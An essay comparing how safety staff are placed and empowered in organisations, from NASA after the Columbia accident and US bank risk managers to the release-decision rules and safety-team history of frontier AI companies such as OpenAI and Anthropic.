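The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Film of the launch showed the strike, and a team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have proved it. They relied on a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller than the foam.

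Safety staff belonged to the groups that handled the problem, and the board describes them as "largely silent". It gives three main reasons:

- **Money.** The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's space centers, so it paid the people who were supposed to check it.
- **Information.** Safety staff could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. They could endorse the program's work or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always knew more.
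- **Overlapping jobs.** One official at the Johnson Space Center held roles for the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters, and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

NASA had already tried to fix this by changing a reporting line. After the *Challenger* accident of 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office that would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programs for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended central funding, but NASA did not adopt it. The headquarters office signed each flight's certificate of readiness, but a task force found in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function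 able to halt a critical part of a mission.

This history counts against the prediction that a separate unit will be effective without the right to make decisions. It also counts against relying on a signature, because someone who cannot check the analysis has little basis for refusing to sign. The usual reply is that the unit was never really separate, and here the board agrees.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could grant exceptions to technical standards. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The existing system had granted exceptions for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the shuttle and its crew. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said,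 as Warwick reported in Flight International.

The board recommended more than a stronger safety department. It also found that NASA's system safety engineers were too far removed from mainstream engineering to influence the shuttle's design, which is the main worry of people who favor embedding. It admired Naval Reactors, the organization responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. There, the engineers who set the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and program managers cannot overrule them to save time or money. Headquarters staff rotate through field posts, much as officers in the Bureau of Aeronautics rotated through the fleet, and the director serves for at least eight years.

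David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, likewise wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, but the approach is hard to transfer. Naval Reactors can enforce technical requirements because engineers know a lot about what makes a reactor safe. Nobody has an equally reliable set of requirements for a frontier model, so an AI company's technical authority would have to develop many of its standards while enforcing them. The board also chose its cases for their good records and did not look for organizations with the same structure that had failed, so we can't tell from its examples how much of the success came from structure.

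BTW Media reports that NASA created independent engineering capacity and flew the shuttle *Discovery* in July 2005. An outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. *Discovery*'s tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign the tank.

By the next flight, in 2006, safety officials had become willing to object at the highest level. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because of the remaining foam risk. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight returned safely.

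### Risk managers at American banks

Banks employ risk managers to stop traders and executives from taking chances that could ruin the bank. Like AI safety staff, they restrain colleagues who are paid to bring in business. But there are many banks, and they publish their losses, so researchers can compare them statistically. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

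Ellul and Yerramilli combined six facts about each company in each year into an index of how strong and independent its risk management was. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the company's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average.

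The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. An index higher by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much companies differ) went with about 11% lower tail risk. From 1995 to 2010, the reduction was between 5% and 13%, depending on the method. The average loss on a bad day was 4.7%, so a company with an index one standard deviation higher would have lost about 4.1% to 4.4%.

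The benefit is modest, and risk management may not have caused all of it. A bank that was already cautious might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans on its own. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this in two ways. First, they compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent culture of caution. But a bank could still become more cautious and strengthen its controls at the same time.

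Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also predicted each company's controls from changes at other companies of similar size between 1998 and 2000, after a financial crisis in Russia. Those changes shouldn't reflect the company's own appetite for risk, and stronger predicted controls still went with lower tail risk. But the test is valid only if the changes had no other connection with the company's later risk, and a 1999 law that opened new lines of business to banks could have affected large and small banks differently. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

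It is also unclear how risk managers made the difference, if they did. At first, companies with a higher index seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the center of the crisis. But this gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for a more complicated relationship between a company's size and its holdings.

The study is relevant to AI companies mainly because of what its index measures, which is the risk officer's rank and pay and the board's attention. The index doesn't cover whom the officer reported to or whether the officer could veto a trade. When Ellul and Yerramilli analyzed the components separately, lower tail risk during the crisis was associated mainly with the board committee's experience and activity, while higher profits were associated mainly with the officer's relative pay. The effect of a warning may depend as much on how informed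 the recipient is as on how powerful the person giving it is. Merely having a risk officer could not explain differences between the banks by 2008, because by then all of them had one.

The banks that suffered the worst losses in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any faster. Even a large, visible loss may not persuade an organization to give its risk staff more power.

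### Responsible-AI staff in technology companies

The jobs most like those of today's AI safety staff were in "responsible AI", the industry's term for making AI systems fair, private, transparent and otherwise safe for the public. People in these jobs dealt mostly with harms such as biased decisions, which are less severe than the catastrophes that frontier safety teams study. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 of them for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, poorly informed trade-offs with performance, and incentives that worked against the interviewees in companies that acted only under outside pressure. Participants in a workshop on the early results recommended giving people at several levels of a company a veto.

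For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff. Most product teams were friendly to ethics staff, who struggled because leaders set launch dates, product managers controlled the time and money, and they themselves could not require changes before a launch. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the team in "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". A director at another company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

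Staff had better experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, which supports the case for early access. But being close to product teams did not fix incentives, because companies rewarded people for meeting numerical targets and the benefits of ethics work were hard to measure. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the personal relationships that staff relied on to get anything done. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another worker left a company because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle and would have no protection if he did.

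These accounts may not be typical. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Those who agreed may have been unusually unhappy, or the most unhappy may have been too afraid to talk. People in many departments also think their work deserves more time and money, so complaints alone do not show that a company made bad decisions.

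*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much broader review, covering 161 studies of people working in industry, the latest from August 2025. It found that companies had made real progress by creating specialist jobs, adopting formal policies and making some kinds of testing routine. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders frequently resisted when employees proposed work that would delay a launch. The evidence still consists mostly of what staff told researchers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

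Specialist jobs have spread without a matching rise in priority, which suggests that companies can build a safety function faster than they give it influence. Giving the work to product managers may not help either. They control most daily decisions about a product, but *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) argues that they mainly uphold standards set by senior leaders and have little independent authority over ethics.

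Staff found ways to persuade people who did not share their concerns. One of the staff Ali and colleagues interviewed avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. In several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff won support by pointing to existing or expected laws. A legal requirement gives a product manager a practical reason to want the safety work done, much as the need for scouts gave battleship admirals a reason to want planes.

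## Who may stop a release at the frontier AI companies

The responsible-AI staff in these studies could rarely stop a launch. Safety staff at most frontier AI companies are in a similar position. They test a model and recommend what to do, and executives decide. The companies differ in who stands between the testers and the executives, who can overrule the executives, and how much of this they have put in writing.

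### From a test result to a launch at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own development. It sets two thresholds for each, based on the risk of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the "High" level makes an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. A model at the "Critical" level opens a new route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards even while it develops the model, and must halt development until it has worked out what adequate safeguards would be.

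Suppose OpenAI's testers discovered what Larkfield's tester discovered, that a model will coach an amateur through growing a dangerous bacterium. The model would probably be at the High level for biology, which concerns meaningful help to novices beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. The finding would then take this route:

1. Testers run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that signals a possible crossing. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so that its safety training doesn't hide what it can do.
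2. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for slower and costlier tests, such as laboratory studies.
3. If the model has crossed, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it and how well those protections work.
4. The group recommends release, further testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards.
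5. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

The group considers the test scores, the quality of the tests and other evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a score above the preset level doesn't settle the question. This discretion lets the group act on a danger that the tests missed, but it could also let the group find reasons to dismiss an inconvenient score.

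OpenAI's leaders choose the group's members, who serve for one year and may be reappointed at the leaders' discretion. They also choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The leaders can act without the group so that it cannot "filibuster" a launch, which is sensible because a small committee could otherwise block any release by never finishing its review. But the framework also directs the group to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. That instruction and the leaders' control over reappointment both give a member who wants a second term a reason to ask for less.

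Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the company's Safety Advisory Group. The framework OpenAI published that month did not name the other members. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept the promise. The framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

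OpenAI's head of preparedness, who runs this work day to day, has no separate vote on launches. The company advertised for the job in December 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the role would lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. The rules for launch decisions mention the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board, but not the head of preparedness.

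OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a launch warrants them. Its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) list the US and UK government AI safety institutes and three independent testing organizations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. In November 2026 it announced a closer arrangement, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. The arrangement has protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Working inside the company should help these assessors find more, but OpenAI invited them and decides whether to invite them again.

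### The board's Safety and Security Committee

Under the framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works, demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Some news reports describe the committee as having more power than this. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch, the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra.

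These two accounts describe different rights. If the committee must approve each release, a launch can't go ahead until it has read the evidence, whereas a board that can only reverse decisions has to object in time, and an objection a week after release may achieve little. The agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it restructured its business, support something in between. They allow the committee to halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would permit it, but that power does not by itself require the committee to approve every launch.

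Unlike OpenAI's safety staff, the committee therefore has the right to stop a release. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so it is also further from the builders than any team inside the company could be. Because of that distance, it depends on the company for most of what it knows. NASA's headquarters safety office was in a similar position when it signed each shuttle flight's certificate of readiness without being able to check the analysis behind it.

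OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since the company created it in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff. That September the company announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it and that Altman had left.

On September 9, 2026, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board and the committee. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop one of the main methods for training language models there. He later founded a center that studies whether a model could threaten the people who control it. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

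A committee member who can read the technical evidence is harder to mislead with a summary that understates the risks. In the study of American banks, lower risk during the financial crisis was associated mainly with the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. But adding one expert doesn't give a committee its own testers. Christiano asks outsiders to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and his appointment is not yet such a result.

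### Who can change OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's leaders decide on changes to the Preparedness Framework as they decide on launches, after a recommendation from the advisory group. They can therefore reject a finding that would stop a release, or change the rule under which it would do so. In 2025 they changed the rules, at least in part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see the framework updated but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it had dropped a promise to test models after extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering.

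OpenAI's second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a stricter process for amendments. OpenAI published it on May 28, 2026, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary for oversight, and OpenAI must publish the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The framework also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on a deployment.

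OpenAI can also relax its safeguards without changing any rule. It may do so if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

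A reasonable argument for this provision is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help protects few people and drives away the careful company's customers. The argument is weaker when several companies reason the same way, because they can all keep lowering their standards as the least careful developer does, while each stays slightly more careful than that developer.

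The duty to halt development had its first real test in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused AI development over safety concerns. On August 18, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, OpenAI said it was revising the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, most of the framework dates from 2023, and models had begun to approach the thresholds its writers had imagined.

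The timing could mean that OpenAI had learned where its rules were too weak, or that it had found them too expensive. OpenAI gave the first explanation and said the new version would bring safeguards in training and deployment together. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was at the Critical level, still using the old thresholds. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards for research, internal use and release. The most important points to check in a new framework are whether it keeps the duty to halt and who may declare the halt over.

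### Anthropic's scaling officer and trust

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff report on what a new Claude model can do and, where necessary, on its safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to apply the safety rules, then decide together whether to go ahead. They must send their decision and the reports to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it.

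If both signatures are required, the officer has something close to a veto, which is more than OpenAI gives anyone on its safety staff. The policy doesn't specify what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, and the chief executive has more power.

The officer can also be one of the people who build the models. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder who understands the models will find a weak argument sooner than an outsider would, and colleagues will find him hard to ignore. But he also has more at stake in the company's research than an outsider would. The investigators of the *Columbia* accident criticized a similar overlap of roles at NASA.

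Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to provide independent oversight. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors, but they can't cancel a launch themselves. Replacing directors takes much longer than releasing a model, so the trust's influence on any single release depends on whether the directors and executives expect the trustees to act later.

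When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That provision mattered less while a small number of investors held the shares. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. If the provision is still in force, the trust's independence now depends partly on how the company divided the votes among its founders, early investors and new shareholders.

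In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Under the earlier policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards would have obliged the company's executives to stop. The argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. The Center for AI Safety cited the decision in a critical statement in November 2026, TNW reported.

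A company's internal arrangements matter more when no binding rule governs its releases. Such a rule settles part of the argument over a delay before anyone knows which launch it will affect. Without one, safety staff have to win that argument during the launch, when the company has the most to lose by waiting. A safety officer with the same role in release decisions could therefore stop fewer releases.

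### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, one or more councils approve response plans that may put a model's deployment or further development on hold. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. Tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels, and staff draw up a response plan after an alert. The September 2025 version also requires a review of the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. It extends such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

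A council that approves a plan has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, which only makes recommendations. However, Google's framework names three councils only as examples of bodies that might approve a plan, so an outsider can't tell which must agree in a particular case or whether Google's chief executive could overrule them. The councils are also made up of insiders. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has led the one that deals with the most advanced AI.

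Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, the company stops developing a model if it rates the risk "critical", does not release it if the risk is "high", and may release it with suitable precautions if the risk is "moderate". A leadership team decides after reviewers have assessed the remaining risk, but Meta does not say who is on the team or who could overrule it. This is a serious gap because Meta has published the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of many models, and nobody can withdraw a model once other people have copied its weights.

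xAI, the company behind the Grok models, took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It set numerical limits for release. On a set of forbidden requests, for instance, a model must answer fewer than one in 20. Outsiders can check a number like that more easily than a promise to exercise judgment, though a model that answers one in 25 may still help a persistent user, who can ask 25 times. xAI also planned to make "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. It did not set out who could release a model that missed the limits, or who could hold back one that met them but still worried its testers.

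The table compares the published rules, with the date of each version.

| Company and rules | Reporting line | Decision right of safety staff | Final decider | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety teams under the chief research officer; company leaders choose the advisory group | Advise | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse, and its committee can halt a release | Testers whom OpenAI invites |
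| Anthropic, 2025; pause commitments dropped February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior executive | Officer shares the decision | Chief executive and officer together | Trust that may choose most directors; periodic outside review of procedures |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Councils of senior staff | Councils approve response plans | Councils; power to overrule them unclear | Outside experts at the company's discretion |
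| Meta, February 2025 | Not specified | Review and advise | Leadership team, members not named | Outside experts at the company's discretion |
| xAI, August 2025 | "Risk owners" for particular dangers | Not specified | Not specified | No binding check |

At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people with a formal safety role share in the decision to release a model, but some of them also lead the research they judge. OpenAI's board committee is separate from the people who build the models and can halt a release, but it doesn't run its own tests. None of the five companies has published an arrangement that lets the people who run the tests stop a release.

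### How independent raters score the rules

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from the research organization SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would have scored 54%.

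The shortfall was greatest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices in use would have earned 75% in this area, while the median score was 20%. This is surprising because a company can write down who has the final say without any scientific advance, and other industries offer plenty of examples to copy, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of frontier AI.

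Anthropic scored 75% on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25%, and the rest, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

Such phrases make it hard to judge whether a finding determined a decision, because a promise to consider a pause is compatible with pausing, not pausing or never discussing it. Companies have a fair reason to keep some discretion, since a rigid rule about a danger nobody understands may be wrong. But they could still name the person who exercises that discretion.

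These scores measure what a company has written down. The researchers acknowledge that practice may differ from the documents, that they checked whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgment. A company with an officer who approves every launch could outscore one whose chief executive listens carefully to an informal adviser. The scores also predate Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitments and OpenAI's second rulebook.

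The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts assigned grades based on 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, and Meta and xAI a D. In December 2025, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while Anthropic remained at a C+.

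Both projects rank the same company first, but they draw on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Both also give companies credit for disclosure, which is reasonable for helping outsiders hold a company to its word but less so for learning which company would actually stop a release.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to participating companies' most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies then approved which private details METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals and did not tie it to releases, so it can't serve as a final check on a launch, but it covers internal models that a launch review might never examine.

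### What the law requires

California's SB 53 makes some of these voluntary rules enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law doesn't give state officials the power to stop a release. It may also encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because those contain fewer commitments they could violate, though public ratings and customers' demands discourage this.

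The European Union gives more detail on how a company should arrange its safety work. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which asks them to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four roles. A board or similar body provides oversight, executives are responsible for managing the risks, a senior executive supports and monitors that management, and auditors or others check that the risks are managed adequately. To help companies comply, METR (2025) published a model framework, which covers defining these responsibilities, providing resources and promoting a healthy attitude to risk.

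The executive who holds the monitoring role must not also be responsible for the business activities that create the risk, such as research and product development. This rule makes separation a regulatory standard, at least for one person near the top. It seems to exclude OpenAI's chief research officer, to whom its safety teams report, and a chief science officer such as Anthropic's Kaplan. Either company could comply by giving the role to someone else, and the Code does not require every tester to report to that person.

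OpenAI's public rulebook does not name an individual for the role. It makes one subsidiary responsible for compliance in the United States and an Irish subsidiary responsible in the European Union, where the Irish company's board oversees the risks. The rulebook is a summary, so the fuller version for regulators may contain names. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

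The US government has forced models off the market. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12 the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

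A government can stop a release however the company is organized, and it doesn't lose revenue when a launch is delayed. But it has other interests, including trade and rivalry with China, and it needs reliable tests of its own. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticized the existing government tests. Some members of Congress want a firmer legal basis for intervention. In August they were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

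The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details about its testing arrangement. Without those details, a company's safety staff can't know which of their findings would lead the government to block a model, and outsiders can't tell whether a safety finding or some other concern prompted a particular intervention.

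## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023-2026

OpenAI's record is a better test of what placement does than a comparison of different companies' rules, because companies differ in too many other ways. OpenAI kept moving its safety staff while its main product, a large language model that people use through ChatGPT, stayed much the same. This makes it possible to compare the company with its own past, as Ellul and Yerramilli did with banks. Safety staff could only advise on launches under both the 2023 and the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the record mostly shows what happens when the other four parts of placement change.

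### Superalignment

In mid-2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out within four years how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people are safe. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. Both resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its wider research.

The team was less separate from the people building the models than its reputation suggests, since one of its two leaders was also the company's chief scientist. Its claim to independence rested mainly on the promise of a fifth of the company's computing power. The New Yorker reported that the team received only 5 to 10 percent of the promised amount, and Tech Brew adds that it came on the oldest hardware.

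In its announcement, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, so a slow first year would not by itself have broken the promise. But OpenAI closed the team before it could make up any shortfall in later years, and the team evidently had no way to make the company provide the computing power sooner.

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control future models and had no known role in launch decisions. Its history shows how OpenAI treated a safety team's budget, but it is only indirect evidence of how the company would have treated a safety warning.

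### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage's team, AGI Readiness, advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. The Obsolete Newsletter's *OpenAI is nothing without its people* reproduces the farewell message in which he told colleagues where everyone would go. The economists moved to a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other staff joined various teams. Some projects went to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was building.

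TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Brundage's message suggests that it inherited at least as much from AGI Readiness, which did policy work. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment in February 2026, after 16 months, and made Achiam "chief futurist". According to Intelligibberish's critical blog post *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026), the company reassigned the team's seven members and gave Achiam no new team to lead. No public evidence connects Mission Alignment with a launch decision either, so closing it probably removed little control over launches.

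### Preparedness

Preparedness matters more for releases because its tests inform the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, and moved him to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team.

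That April, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had distributed preparedness work across several teams. The company filled the top Preparedness post again in February 2026, hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. He ran Preparedness for about five months before moving to work on AI that improves itself. None of the three heads held the post for a year, whereas the director of Naval Reactors, which the *Columbia* investigators cited as a model, serves for at least eight years.

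The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the team's work among existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), Engadget's summary of the report, uses OpenAI's own word for the change, "streamlining", in its headline. OpenAI told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and pointed to the research leaders who report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

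Neither side disputes that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking, but they disagree about whether that arrangement is still a team. The answer matters if it determines whether anyone other than Jain is expected to combine the separate results.

The arrangement also resembles the one OpenAI's spokesperson described 15 months earlier. If Preparedness was already spread across several teams for much of 2025, the change in July 2026 was less of a break than the headlines implied, and comparing findings from before and after that month would not cleanly show the difference between a separate unit and an embedded one.

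TNW wrote that under the old structure a named team "owned" the decision that a model had reached a critical threshold. OpenAI's rules gave Preparedness less authority than that, since the advisory group judged the evidence and executives made the decision. Still, having a named team gave regulators and reporters someone to question afterward.

### The merger with research

OpenAI moved its safety organization into the research division in March 2026, and in July it merged safety and research under Mia Glaese. According to TNW, the July change was the second time in less than two years that safety staff had come under a research leader. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. He had been responsible for both model alignment and the Preparedness tests. Jain, who had led safety teams before, took over temporarily.

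Mark Chen's stated reasons for the merger were to give safety work an earlier role and a more direct one, which are separate aims. Safety staff who sit with the people building the models can get information earlier. Whether they have more direct influence depends on who makes launch decisions, and the merger left those with the chief executive or a delegate. A worrying result may now reach Chen faster, but Chen is also in charge of getting the next model built.

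The table scores each unit on the five parts of placement.

| Unit | Reporting line | Careers | Budget | Access to information | Decision right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023 to May 2024 | Mixed: the chief scientist was one of its two leaders | Unclear | Separate on paper; a tenth or less of the promise arrived | Embedded: close to research | None known over launches |
| AGI Readiness, to October 2024 | Separate: advised executives and the board | Staff joined other teams when the leader left | Unclear | Mixed: senior leaders listened, but the company limited what staff published | Advise |
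| Mission Alignment, 2024 to February 2026 | Unclear | Staff moved to other work when the team closed | Unclear | Unclear | None known over launches |
| Preparedness, from 2023 | Mixed: under the head of safety systems, at times spread across teams | No head lasted a year | Embedded: the executive who decides on launches also provides resources | Tests models before launch | Advise |
| All safety teams, from July 2026 | Embedded: under the chief research officer | Embedded: research managers above them | Unclear | Embedded: earlier access is the stated aim | Advise |

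Outsiders know least about the teams' budgets. The only figure for what a team actually received comes from a magazine investigation published almost two years after the team no longer existed.

### What the people who left could see

Leike was in a good position to see how leaders set priorities and allocated computing power. In the posts announcing his resignation, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point." But his team did not review launches, so his complaint that safety had lost out to products is better evidence about resources than about any particular release.

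Sutskever led the same team as Leike and left the same week, yet he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn report. He may have judged the company differently, but both men left while OpenAI still required departing employees to either sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize it or lose their vested shares. According to The Obsolete Newsletter, those shares often made up the vast majority of an employee's total pay. The requirement became public the day after Leike left, and OpenAI soon dropped it. Under such a rule, criticism is more credible because the critic risks losing money, while praise or silence is very weak evidence of what a former employee thinks.

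Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. By his figures, slightly less than half had left, though some later accounts reported more than half. Kokotajlo had left in April and was estimating from outside. He said people had left steadily through individual decisions, not in a coordinated walkout.

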